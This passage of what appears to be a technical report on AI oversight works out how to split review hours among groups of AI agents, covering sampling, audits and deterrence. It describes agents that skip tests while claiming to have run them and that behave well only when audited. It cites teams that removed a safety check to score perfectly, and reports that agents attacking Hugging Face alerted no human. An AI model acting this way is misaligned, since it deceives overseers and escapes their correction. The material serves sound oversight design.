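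The models also differ on whether to pay for team results. Baldenius and colleagues often favour it because they assume teammates can see each other's effort and make binding agreements. Camboni and Porcellacchia assume workers can do neither and might expect the worst. For AI agents, the answer may depend on whether they can read each other's logs, and the overseer can often control that access.

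Ray's advice to match the best supervisors with the best workers applies to teams of identical workers whose choices don't depend on each other. Halac and colleagues recommend mixing agents that are easy to motivate with agents that are hard to motivate, so that the former can reassure the latter. An overseer can't fully follow both recommendations, because evenly mixed groups leave no best team for the best supervisor.

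Scores from mixed groups are also less useful for comparing models than scores from groups that each run a single model. But if one model uses more tokens per check, single-model groups would put the agents that use more tokens together. An overseer could use mixed groups for ordinary work and occasionally run single-model groups on comparable tasks.

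## Dividing review hours to measure quality and catch errors

After forming the groups, the overseer still has to decide which agents to spend the 12 review hours on. The best choice depends on whether the overseer wants to measure quality or catch errors. Suppose for now that reviews don't change how agents behave and that reviewers never make mistakes.

### Measuring average quality

Suppose reviewers mark each agent's work out of 100 and the overseer wants to know the average for all 48 agents. If all eight members of a group do work of similar quality, a single review gives a good estimate of the group's average. A group that produces both excellent and terrible work needs more reviews.

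Let group $g$ have $N_g$ agents, and let its spread $S_g$ be the standard deviation of their marks. Reviewers examine $n_g$ of these agents, drawn at random, and each review takes $h_g$ hours. The overseer estimates each group's total mark and adds up the results. The variance of this sum is

$$V = \sum_g N_g^2 S_g^2\left(\frac{1}{n_g}-\frac{1}{N_g}\right).$$

The term $1/N_g$ is the finite-population correction, which makes the variance zero if reviewers examine every member of the group. It doesn't depend on $n_g$, so it doesn't affect the best plan.

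One more review in group $g$ lowers the variance by about $N_g^2S_g^2/n_g^2$ and takes $h_g$ hours. Under the best plan, this reduction per hour is the same in every group, since otherwise the overseer could do better by moving time from one group to another. Solving for $n_g$ gives

$$n_g = H\,\frac{N_gS_g/\sqrt{h_g}}{\sum_j N_jS_j\sqrt{h_j}}.$$

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the idea behind Neyman allocation in 1934. The method gives each group a number of reviews proportional to the group's size times its spread, divided by the square root of the time a review takes.

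Suppose the six groups have spreads of 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 25. The groups are the same size and every review takes an hour, so only the spreads affect how many reviews each group gets. The spreads add up to 60, so 12 reviews works out to one for every 5 points of spread.

| Group | Spread | Equal hours | Variance over sample size | Neyman hours | Variance over sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
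| 1 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 1 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| 6 | 25 | 2 | 312.5 | 5 | 125 |
| Total | | 12 | 450 | 12 | 300 |

The finite-population correction subtracts 112.5 from both totals, leaving 337.5 and 187.5. The standard error of the average for all 48 agents falls from 3.1 marks to 2.3. An overseer who divided the time equally would need 18 hours to get the standard error down to 2.3 marks.

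Nearly all the benefit comes from the sixth group, and there would be none if the spreads were equal. If each review in the sixth group took four hours, that group would get two and a half times as many reviews as the first group instead of five times.

### Estimating the spreads

The overseer doesn't know the spreads at the start, and a single group score can't reveal them. The usual solution is a pilot, a small first round of reviews. If reviewers give $n$ agents in a group the marks $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with average $\bar x$, the estimated variance is

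$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar x)^2.$$

Two marks of 60 and 70 give a variance of 50 and a spread of about 7. A single mark is its own average, so the variance formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A mark of 60 could come from a group with an average of 60 and a spread of 5, or from one with an average of 75 and a spread of 25.

The Neyman plan above allots only one review a day to each of three groups. To check the spread of marks within one of those groups later, the overseer would have to compare marks from different days, and differences between them would also reflect any change in the group's average.

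A pilot with two or more reviews per group can still mislead. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies the same problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. If all the pilot results in one group happen to be identical, the group's estimated spread is zero and Neyman's formula gives it no further observations. An overseer following the formula would therefore stop reviewing a group if its pilot consisted of two reviews that both gave a mark of 70.

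Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when equal division is better than Neyman allocation. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 observations split between two groups, Neyman allocation does worse if one group's true spread is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. A pilot of 50 narrows the range to 0.81–1.23. By the same formula, two observations per group are too few regardless of the true spreads, because the expected variance is infinite. Outcomes with frequent extreme values require even larger pilots.

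In the running example, dividing a week's reviews equally gives each group ten, as in the pilot of 20. Where the spreads differ, they differ by a factor of at least two, so the pilot would probably be worthwhile. But an overseer can't assume that real groups differ this much. Cai and Rafi looked at ten completed experiments from a registry of economic trials and often found similar spreads in the treatment and control groups.

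Yamin proposes a more cautious rule. It computes a confidence interval for each spread and, with two groups, applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. The division stays close to equal when the intervals are wide and moves towards Neyman allocation as they narrow. In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, the ordinary method had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, while the cautious rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than equal division.

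Equal division did well in those simulations, with a variance at most 5.59% above the ideal. In the running example, its variance before the finite-population correction is 50% above the Neyman figure because the invented spreads are so uneven.

Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations out of a total of $n$. The running example has 240 reviews over four weeks, so the pilot would take about 39 reviews, or just over three days. But the rule is for two groups, and with six groups it leaves only six or seven reviews for each.

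### Correcting automated grades with a few reviews

Suppose an automated grader can mark every agent's log cheaply, but the overseer doesn't know how accurate it is. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a few human reviews to correct the average of many automated grades. Let $f_i$ be the automated grade for agent $i$ and $Y_i$ the mark a human reviewer would give. If reviewers examine $n$ of the $N$ agents at random, the estimated average is

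$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}(Y_i-f_i).$$

For example, suppose the automated grades average 80 across all 48 agents. A person reviews the work of 12 of them and gives marks that average 6 points below the automated grades for those 12. The estimate is then 80 − 6 = 74. If the automated grader scores every agent too high, subtracting this average difference removes the bias.

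The estimate is precise if the gap between the human mark and the automated grade is similar from agent to agent. Suppose human marks and automated grades each have a variance of 400. If their correlation is 0.8, the gap has a variance of 160, so using the automated grades makes the estimate much more precise than using reviews alone. If their correlation is only 0.3, the gap has a variance of 560, which is higher than that of the human marks, and the overseer would do better to ignore the automated grades.

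A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this problem by multiplying the automated grades by a weight $\lambda$. The best weight, which Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, restrict to between 0 and 1, is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

The remaining variance is then 144 for a correlation of 0.8 and 364 for a correlation of 0.3. Both are below 400, so even a poor grader helps a little if the overseer has enough reviews to estimate the weight.

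When automated grades are available, Neyman's formula should use the spread that remains after this correction, so that review hours go to the groups where the automated grader is least informative. If the grader's marks for the sixth group correlated at 0.98 with human marks, that group's remaining spread would fall from 25 to about 5. It would then need no more reviews than the first group, even though its quality varies far more.

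### Learning where to review

An overseer can also do without a separate pilot and let each review guide the next, which is a form of *active sampling*. Ye and colleagues start with a few human labels for each task. After that, they give each new label to the task with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_gA_g}{h_gn_g^2},$$

where $w_g$ is the task's importance and $A_g$ is the variance that remains after the tuned correction. This is the reduction in variance per unit of cost from the Neyman derivation. Since an early estimate of $A_g$ may be too low by chance, their method raises it by an allowance that is larger for tasks with few labels. A task that looked easy at first therefore gets another chance.

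In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, this method came within 3.4% of the best possible allocation, compared with 36.4% for equal division. It needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than equal division for the same error. In a real survey, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's answers to 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. In the running example, a 22.7% saving would be about 2.7 hours a day, and a 4.5% saving would be about half an hour.

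The model's predictions did not help with 26 of the 68 survey questions. It predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of them, and on the other five its predictions were negatively correlated with people's answers. An overseer might likewise find an automated grader useful for only some kinds of work.

Active sampling can also work at the level of individual agents. The overseer gives agent $i$ a probability $p_i$ of review, higher where the automated grade is more likely to be badly wrong, and estimates the average as

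$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{Y_i-f_i}{p_i}\right].$$

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for the uneven selection. A reviewed agent that had a 10% chance of review counts ten times, because on average nine similar agents went unreviewed for each one reviewed. The best probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the grader's error divided by the square root of the review's length, which is Neyman's rule again. Ye and colleagues cite a method by Fisch and colleagues (2024) that sets these probabilities from the automated grader's confidence.

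The estimate stays unbiased if the overseer sets the probabilities before seeing the human marks. If earlier marks influence later choices, the usual confidence intervals may not be valid.

### Removing the most harm

An overseer who wants to catch errors before release should spend the next hour where it is expected to remove the most harm. Let $w_i$ be the probability that agent $i$'s work is wrong, $f_i$ the probability that a review leads to a repair if it is, and $L_i$ the harm if nobody repairs it. The expected harm removed per hour is

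$$\frac{w_i\,f_i\,L_i}{h_i}.$$

The overseer ranks the agents by this number and works down the list until time runs out. When reviews differ in length, the ranking is only approximate, because the next review may not fit into the time left.

The table adds made-up fault rates and harms to the six groups. It assumes that every review of faulty work leads to a repair and that the overseer can't tell the members of a group apart beforehand.

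| Group | Spread | Fault rate | Harm per fault | Harm removed per hour | Hours to measure quality | Hours to remove harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 200 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 30 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Group 1 has the fewest faults, but it might be writing payment software, where a fault does a lot of harm. It gets eight hours under the correction plan and one under the measurement plan. Group 6 has the most faults and the widest spread, but its faults do so little harm that it gets no hours under the correction plan. The correction plan removes an expected 104 points of harm a day, compared with 49 under the measurement plan.

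The hours are also more concentrated when they are used to catch errors than when they are used to measure quality. In measuring a group's average, the overseer learns less from each further review than from the one before. For catching errors, the eighth review in group 1 is as useful as the first, because the overseer has no reason to think the eighth agent's work is any safer. If automated grades or logs showed which members were most likely to be wrong, reviewers would check those first, each further review would be less useful, and some hours would move to other groups.

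How repairable a fault is can matter as much as how likely it is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which the researchers had made wrong by inserting errors. When there was time to review only 144 answers, nearly all of those selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by risk, repairability and impact. But ranking by risk alone led to about 43 repairs, while the combined ranking led to about 102.

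The second ranking did better because it put errors such as a wrong number first, which a reviewer can correct from the source table. In a breakdown of one run, reviewers using it never reached the answers that overstated how far a finding applied. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, this ranking also left more harm, because the severe errors were harder to fix.

The test was somewhat favourable to the second ranking. It used no human reviewers. A fixed rule decided which errors counted as repairable, and both this rule and the ranking's repairability scores depended on the type of error the researchers had inserted. When they randomly changed the scores by up to 0.3, the ranking still beat risk alone in 84.3% of trials. The test also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. An overseer who can stop a release can prevent harm without repairing the work,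 so repairability should then carry less weight.

### Using the group score as a screen

The group score can help the overseer decide where to look for faults. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed using fewer blood tests by mixing several people's samples and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool, while a positive result would mean testing each person separately.

Suppose a single faulty contribution always makes a group fail, and reviewers then examine all its members. If each agent has an independent probability $p$ of producing a fault, the expected number of review hours for 48 agents in groups of eight is

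$$48\left[1-(1-p)^8\right].$$

A 2% fault rate requires about 7 hours of review a day, within the 12 available. A 10% rate requires about 27 hours, because more than half the groups fail on an average day. Average demand reaches 12 hours at a fault rate of about 3.5%.

Even at 2%, some days would exceed the budget, because two or more groups fail on about 22% of days and reviewing two groups takes 16 hours. The overseer would then have to choose which groups to review based on expected harm, or let some work wait until the next day.

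Smaller groups make the screen more useful. With 12 groups of four, the expected time falls to about 4 hours at a 2% fault rate and 17 hours at 10%. In blood testing, smaller pools require more tests, which limits how small they should be. An overseer who doesn't have to produce the group scores doesn't face this limit, though someone else may have to do more grading.

Reviews also take less time when faults occur together. If all eight agents in a group always fail together, a 2% fault rate means that only 2% of groups fail, and the reviews take about one hour a day. Review time could fall toward this figure if the agents are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

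In practice, a group score will sometimes pass a group that contains a fault. Suppose this happens to 30% of faulty groups, however many faults they contain. At a 2% fault rate, the 48 agents produce about one fault a day, so roughly three faults get through every two weeks. The expected review time also falls from 7 hours to 5, which makes the worse screen look more efficient. An overseer who counted only the faults that reviewers found would estimate the fault rate at 1.4% instead of 2%.

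False alarms use up review time. If 10% of the groups without faults fail anyway, reviewing them adds about 4 hours a day at the 2% fault rate. The overseer at least learns of these mistakes, because the reviewers find nothing wrong.

False passes are most dangerous when agents can cause them. In Malenfant's game, teams reached perfect scores with instructions that removed the safety check, so a screen based on the score would not have flagged them for review.

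### Reviewing work before it is finished

So far reviewers have examined only finished work. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* schedules a fixed number of reviews during one agent's task. It assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants with each stage after a review, and that the drift follows the same pattern every time. In its model, each review removes a fixed fraction of the expected error in the stages since the previous review, and later reviews take more effort because there is more to read.

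If all reviews cost the same, the number of stages between them should differ by at most one. If reviews cost more at later stages, they should happen closer to the start, and the gaps between them should stay the same or get longer. If costs rise steeply enough, all the reviews should take place in the first few stages.

The paper tests this in two experiments, each with three reviews in a ten-stage task. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the other it built ten web pages. Quality is scored from 1 to 10. The amount of reading is measured by the number of tokens read for the related-work sections and by the sum of the stage numbers for the web pages.

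| Reviews after stages | Papers: reading cost | Papers: quality | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Reviews clearly helped, but their timing made little difference to the quality of the papers. The five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where three late reviews cost the most and produced worse pages than three well-spaced ones.

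The experiments are only weak evidence for lengthening the gaps between reviews, because just one of the schedules breaks the rule. The evenly spaced schedule has gaps of 2, 3 and 3 stages, so it also follows the rule, and its web pages scored almost as well as the best. In addition, language models were used as both the human reviewers and the judges. The results support avoiding schedules that place every review late, but they can't show how much time real reviewers would save.

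Early review also has a drawback that is not included in the model. In the running example, reviewers start after the group scores arrive. An overseer who wants to review unfinished work has to choose which agents to review before there are scores to screen with.

### How much review a delegated system needs

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, asks how to divide a limited governance budget across tasks that an AI system handles. Let $\sigma$ be the share of a type of task that the agent gets right before anyone corrects it. The amount of each type to delegate under review, up to a cap, is proportional to

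$$\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}.$$

Under the formula, the amount delegated is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets about 64% of that maximum, and one that is right 30% of the time gets about 42%. The formula assumes that the burden of oversight rises with the square of the amount delegated and is greater for success rates near 0% or 100%.

Azevedo says the result concentrates effort where review is most useful, but warns that the amount delegated is different from the fraction of outputs that people review. The formula therefore can't replace the other two rules for dividing hours. For work that either passes or fails, the spread is $\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is an agent's success rate, so Neyman allocation gives the most reviews to agents that are right half the time. If all faults do equal harm and reviewers can repair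 them all, reviews meant to correct errors go first to the agents with the lowest success rate.

A more useful result for the overseer is the minimum amount of review needed to reach a target. If reviewers examine $K$ of $N$ outputs and catch a fraction $c$ of the errors in them, reaching a success rate of $p_{\min}$ requires

$$\frac{K}{N}\ge\frac{p_{\min}-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)c}.$$

In Azevedo's example, agents are right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target is 80% correct, so people would have to review at least 85% of the outputs. With 12 reviews for 48 agents and the same catch rate, the agents would have to be right about 76% of the time on their own. The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so a screen that picks out likely errors would lower the requirement.

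Corrections can also hide how weak the agents are, which Azevedo calls masking. If agents are right 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of the errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. An overseer who judged the agents by the finished work would rate them 35% too high and might reduce the reviews that produced the good result. Reviewers should therefore record the quality of the work before they correct it.

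In simulations, prioritizing uncertain outputs and sending them to suitable reviewers raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Reducing review capacity lowered quality more than agents' drift or correlated errors did. These simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, so they mainly check the calculations. Azevedo acknowledges that the simulated agents never adapt to review and that the main experiments include no comparison with strong alternatives.

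When one agent uses another's output, Azevedo recommends correcting the earlier agent first, since this protects all the work that depends on it. An overseer can include this in the harm calculation by counting the damage a fault would do to later work.

### Random reviews in groups that look safe

Ranking agents by harm or sending reviewers only to failing groups leaves some agents with no chance of review. The overseer then has to guess about those agents, as with the IRS's targeted audits. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studies how to divide human effort among the parts of an AI assessment, recommends full reviews of a random fraction of cases. AI errors in the unreviewed parts can repeat across many cases, and this risk grows as the review budget shrinks.

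Suppose the overseer keeps the eight reviews in group 1 but spends the other four hours reviewing agents picked at random from the 40 in the remaining groups. The expected harm removed falls by about 10%, from 104 points to about 94. In return, every agent in those groups has a one-in-ten chance of review each day, and the overseer can estimate the fault rate for all 48 agents.

The estimate must use the weights from active sampling. With the fault rates in the earlier table, the true average is 15.8%, but the raw share of faults among the 12 reviewed agents would average only 9.3%. Counting each fault in group 1 once and each fault in the random sample ten times removes this bias. A single day's estimate is still very noisy, because one extra fault among the four random reviews raises it by 21 percentage points. The overseer should combine the results of many days before acting on them.

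Measuring how often the group score passes faulty work takes even longer. In the earlier screening example, with a 2% fault rate and 30% false passes, only about one in 149 agents in the passing groups has a fault. The screen leaves an average of seven hours a day for random reviews, so reviewers would find one of these faults about every 21 working days. A hundred reviews that found no faults would rule out only fault rates above about 3%.

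Random reviews are slow to reveal rare faults, and they remove less harm per hour than well-targeted ones. The overseer can randomly review more work from safe-looking groups whose faults would do the most damage, provided every agent has some chance of review and the quality estimates account for each agent's actual chance. Those chances also determine whether an agent that responds to incentives would expect to get away with poor work.

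## Using audits to change what agents do

An *audit* is a review, chosen at random, whose result changes the agent's reward. Suppose an agent can skip a test and claim to have run it. Skipping gains it $g$ points, an audit catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $F$ points. Skipping therefore changes its average payoff by $g - pF$, and the audit deters the agent if

$$pF > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{g}{F}.$$

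With a gain of 1 point and a penalty of 2.5, the threshold is 0.4. If the overseer spreads the running example's 12 hours evenly, each of the 48 agents has a 0.25 chance of an audit, so the average penalty for skipping is 0.625 points. That is less than the 1-point gain, so all 48 agents skip. Deterring all of them would take more than 19.2 hours of audits a day.

This plan would still look productive, because each of the 12 daily audits would catch an agent that skipped its test. An overseer who judged audits by how many offenders they caught would keep the plan even though it doesn't prevent any agent from skipping tests.

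### Concentrating the audits

Suppose the overseer tells three of the six groups that reviewers will audit four randomly chosen agents in each of the three every day. An agent in those groups has a 0.5 chance of an audit and faces an average penalty of 1.25 points for skipping its tests, so it runs them. The table compares this with other ways to use the same 12 hours.

| Plan | Chance of an audit | Agents deterred | Offenders caught per day |
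|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours in every group | 0.25 | 0 | 12 |
| Three hours in each of four announced groups | 0.375 | 0 | 12 |
| Four hours in each of three announced groups | 0.5 | 24 | 0 |
| Six hours in each of two announced groups | 0.75 | 16 | 0 |
| Four hours in each of three groups, drawn secretly each day | 0.25 | 0 | 12 |

The last plan fails because an agent that doesn't know which groups the overseer has drawn has a 0.5 chance of being in one of them and, if it is, a 0.5 chance of being audited, which brings its overall chance back to 0.25. The announcement deters agents because they learn from it that their own risk is high.

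Reviewers only have to make the higher risk public and should still keep secret which four agents they will pick. The Cato Institute (2022) reports that, in the economic literature, random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and agents can hide what they do.

The 24 agents in the other three groups know they won't be audited, and they all skip their tests. The overseer loses nothing in this example, since they would also have skipped under even coverage. But if skipping gained them only 0.5 points, the threshold would be 0.2. Even coverage would then deter all 48 agents, while concentrating the audits would deter only half of them.

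Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reaches a similar conclusion about drivers and pupils. He finds that incentives should be concentrated when people find it hard to follow the rules. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. An overseer would likewise concentrate audits when the burden of doing the work properly is large compared with the average penalty agents could face if audits were spread evenly.

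Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give a more general theory in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. In their model, police know how the gains from crime vary across the population but can't tell who gains most. Checking everyone at the same rate is best if each equal increase in the chance of a check deters fewer people than the one before. If deterrence instead picks up after a slow start, as it does with a threshold, dividing people into a heavily checked group and a lightly checked group can deter more. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional cases, the best plan needs at most two levels of checking.

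An overseer can sometimes deter more agents by giving those outside the announced set a small chance of audit instead of none. Suppose half of the 48 agents gain 0.5 points from skipping and half gain 1.5, so their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, and the overseer can't tell them apart. Spreading the 12 hours evenly deters only the 24 agents with the low gain. The same hours are enough to give 42 agents a 0.2 chance of audit and six agents a 0.6 chance. If agents exactly at their threshold behave, this deters half of the 42 and all of the six, or 27 in total. If agents outside the announced set were never audited, the overseer could deter at most 24. Eeckhout and colleagues make the same criticism of the scheme in Lazear, which tells pupils that some of the material won't be on the test.

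Concentrating audits on some groups also fails if agents can avoid the audits by moving or delaying work. An agent might pass a task to an agent in an unaudited group, or hold it until the next day, when the overseer announces different groups to audit. The overseer can prevent some of this by auditing the same groups for longer than agents can postpone their work. It can also choose groups that can't pass their tasks to others, or groups whose faults would do the most harm.

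Belgian traffic police use announced checks of this kind. They publish the stretch of motorway and a six-hour period but hide the radar machine. On one motorway in East Flanders, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of a check from about 2% to 24%, and speeding fell by between 8% and 19%, depending on the statistical model. It didn't fall on the roads without checks. When the police could issue more tickets, they increased the number of announced checks from 66 in 2000 to 337 in 2002, but a driver's chance of a check during an announced period stayed near a quarter. This agrees with the theory, in which more resources enlarge the heavily checked set but don't change the level of checking within it. Most speeding drivers kept speeding, so the evidence supports announced checks as a modest deterrent.

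By comparing the two sets, an overseer can also estimate how many more agents each further hour would deter:

$$\frac{M(p_L)-M(p_H)}{p_H-p_L},$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the higher and lower chances of an audit. In the plan with three announced groups, all of the unaudited agents skip and none of the audited ones do, so the formula gives two agents per hour. To learn that all the unaudited agents skip, however, the overseer has to review some of them anyway.

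All of this assumes that audits are accurate. If an audit catches a share $c$ of the agents that skipped and wrongly accuses a share $f$ of those that didn't, the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{g}{(c-f)F}.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, an agent must face a 0.57 chance of an audit to be deterred. The three-group plan would then deter no one, so the overseer would have to drop to two groups.

### What a penalty means for an AI agent

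In training, a penalty is a deduction from the reward, so the trainer can make it large enough to offset a shortage of review hours on average. With coverage of 0.25 for every agent, any penalty above 4 points would deter all 48. A penalty of 200 points would make skipping a bad choice on average with only a 1% chance of an audit. But training relies on samples, and at that audit rate about 99 of every 100 skipped tests would earn their extra point and reinforce skipping. Deterrence would depend on the rare case that an audit caught. Large penalties also do more damage when a reviewer wrongly accuses an agent.

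An announcement affects training only if the model can tell from its input which groups are under audit. If it can't, and all 48 agents share weights, training reflects the average audit chance of 0.25 and favours skipping tests in every group. If it can, training may teach the model to run tests under audit and skip them otherwise. An employer who concentrates audits accepts some shirking in the unaudited groups while the plan lasts, but a trainer who does so might change the weights so that the model also skips tests in later work when it isn't audited.

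In deployment, where the weights usually stay fixed, the overseer might penalise an agent by rejecting its work, taking away some of its tools or replacing the model. These steps can stop a fault from doing more harm, but the threat of them deters only a model that responds to incentives.

Models differed widely in how they responded to stated payoffs in Malenfant's game, so the deterrence threshold could predict one model's behaviour well and another's badly. An overseer would have to test each model at several audit rates.

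Early results may also be misleading. The Cato Institute warns against evaluating enforcement before the people it targets have had time to adjust, because they may find ways around it. A model with fixed weights can adjust only through its instructions, other inputs and any saved memory, so its behavior might change more after its next round of training.

### Why a silent team can stay silent

Even if the penalty is high enough to make good behaviour the best choice, a model may not learn that behaviour in training. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) shows this for agents that can stop unsafe work by reporting it. The paper was motivated by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Investigators of that attack found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

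In the game, each task $e$ brings the team a benefit $b_e$ and has a set of witnesses $W_e$, the agents that can stop it. Agent $i$ either reports ($s_i = 0$) or stays silent ($s_i = 1$), and its choice covers every task it witnesses. A task goes ahead only if all its witnesses stay silent. When the tasks are unsafe, all the agents train on the same team reward:

$$R = \sum_e b_e \prod_{i \in W_e} s_i - \sum_i s_i\,(c_i + F_iA_i).$$

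The product equals 1 if nobody reports the task and 0 otherwise. If agent $i$ stays silent, the team loses $c_i$, plus a fine $F_i$ if the auditor checks that agent ($A_i = 1$). The fine applies even if another witness has already stopped the task. If the auditor checks agent $i$ with probability $a_i$, the team loses $c_i + F_ia_i$ on average when that agent stays silent. Casheekar and Tangirala call this amount the agent's *deterrence*.

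The team is rewarded for finished tasks whether or not they were safe, so a report lowers the reward for every agent, including the one that made it. A team trained without audits can therefore learn not to report, even if its agents never agree to hide anything. Casheekar and Tangirala start from such a team and ask whether adding audits will teach it to report.

Suppose all the agents use one shared policy, which makes each of them silent with probability $p$, and their choices are independent. A task with $k$ witnesses then goes ahead with probability $p^k$. If $B$ is the total benefit of the tasks and $D$ is the total deterrence of the agents, the average reward is

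$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp.$$

Take $B = 1$, $D = 1.5$ and $k = 4$.

| Chance of silence $p$ | Benefit from tasks | Cost of silence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone reports, the team earns zero, which is better than the −0.5 it earns if everyone stays silent. But a silent team that starts to report a little does worse at first. Training of this kind follows the slope of the reward,

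$$J'(p) = kBp^{k-1} - D = 4p^3 - 1.5,$$

which is zero at $p = \sqrt[3]{0.375} \approx 0.72$. Above that point, training moves the team toward silence, and below it, toward reporting. A team that has learned to stay silent almost all the time starts on the wrong side.

The reason is that one report is enough to stop a task. If the chance of silence falls from 1 to 0.99, each task has four witnesses who might now report it, so the average benefit falls by about 0.039, while the team saves only 0.015 in costs. Each task's benefit enters the slope $k$ times near total silence, but only once in a comparison of everyone reporting with everyone staying silent. Reporting is therefore the best policy as soon as $D$ exceeds $B$, but a small move away from total silence leaves the team worse off until $D$ reaches $kB$. More witnesses give an unsafe task more chances of being stopped once agents report,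 but they also make silence harder to unlearn.

In the running example, suppose each group has two unsafe tasks worth 0.5 points each, and a different four of the eight agents witness each task. The fine is 1.5 points, and silence has no other penalty. One hour of audits a day in each group then gives $D = 1.5$, so six hours a day would make reporting the best policy for all 48 agents. Teaching silent agents to report would take more than 16 hours, which exceeds the budget.

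In an example with two witnesses and one task, Casheekar and Tangirala also show that the trap disappears if the auditor charges the same total fine only when the unsafe task goes ahead. The team's reward changes from $p^2 - 1.5p$ to $-0.5p^2$, and now always improves as silence falls. They don't claim that this works with several tasks or other costs of silence.

### Removing silence one policy at a time

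Another solution is to give agents separate policies, so that some can learn to report while others are still silent. Suppose the agents are divided into blocks, and the agents in each block share a policy. Task X is worth 2 points and has one witness in block A and one in block B. Task Y is worth 1 point and has one witness in block B and one in block C. The auditor gives blocks A, B and C total deterrence of 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1.

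1. Silence can earn block A at most the 2 points from X. Its deterrence is higher, so it learns to report whatever the others do.
2. Block A's reports stop X. Silence can now earn block B only the 1 point from Y, which is less than its deterrence of 1.1.
3. Block B's reports stop Y. Silence no longer earns block C anything, so even a deterrence of 0.1 is enough.

If the auditor divides the same 3.3 points of deterrence equally, each block gets 1.1, which is enough for block C to learn to report Y. But blocks A and B can each still gain 2 points from X, so if they start close enough to silence, they stay there, even though reporting everything would earn the team the most.

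In general, the auditor can remove block $g$ from the list if its total deterrence $D_g$ satisfies

$$D_g > \sum_e m_{eg}\,b_e.$$

The sum covers only tasks whose witnesses all belong to blocks still on the list, and $m_{eg}$ is the number of witnesses of task $e$ in block $g$. After removing a block, the auditor drops the tasks that its reports would stop and recalculates the sums. The order of removal doesn't affect which blocks remain at the end.

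Casheekar and Tangirala prove that if this procedure removes every block, training with exact gradients leads to universal reporting from any starting point at which every block has some chance of reporting. If some blocks remain, and each has less deterrence than its sum requires, a team that starts close enough to silence never learns to report all the tasks. The proof does not cover the boundary case in which a remaining block's deterrence exactly equals what its sum requires.

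Because of the factor $m_{eg}$, putting a task's witnesses in the same block requires more auditing. If all $k$ witnesses share a policy, the auditor has to cover the task's benefit $k$ times. If each has a separate policy, covering it once is enough, because the first block to report removes the task for the rest. In one symmetric family of games, the minimum auditing needed to meet the condition with fixed safety margins is exactly $k$ times as great under a single shared policy as under one policy per witness role.

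In the running example, separate policies would reduce the 16 hours to just over four. In each group, the overseer would concentrate audits on two agents that share a policy, one witnessing each task. The other six agents would then need only a very small chance of an audit. This reason to concentrate audits differs from Lazear's in that the unaudited agents also come to report, because their colleagues' reports remove the reward for silence.

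The $k$-fold cost also depends on agents making independent choices. If all the agents instead act on one *common draw*, so that they either all report or all stay silent, every task goes ahead with probability $p$ and the average reward becomes

$$J(p) = (B-D)p.$$

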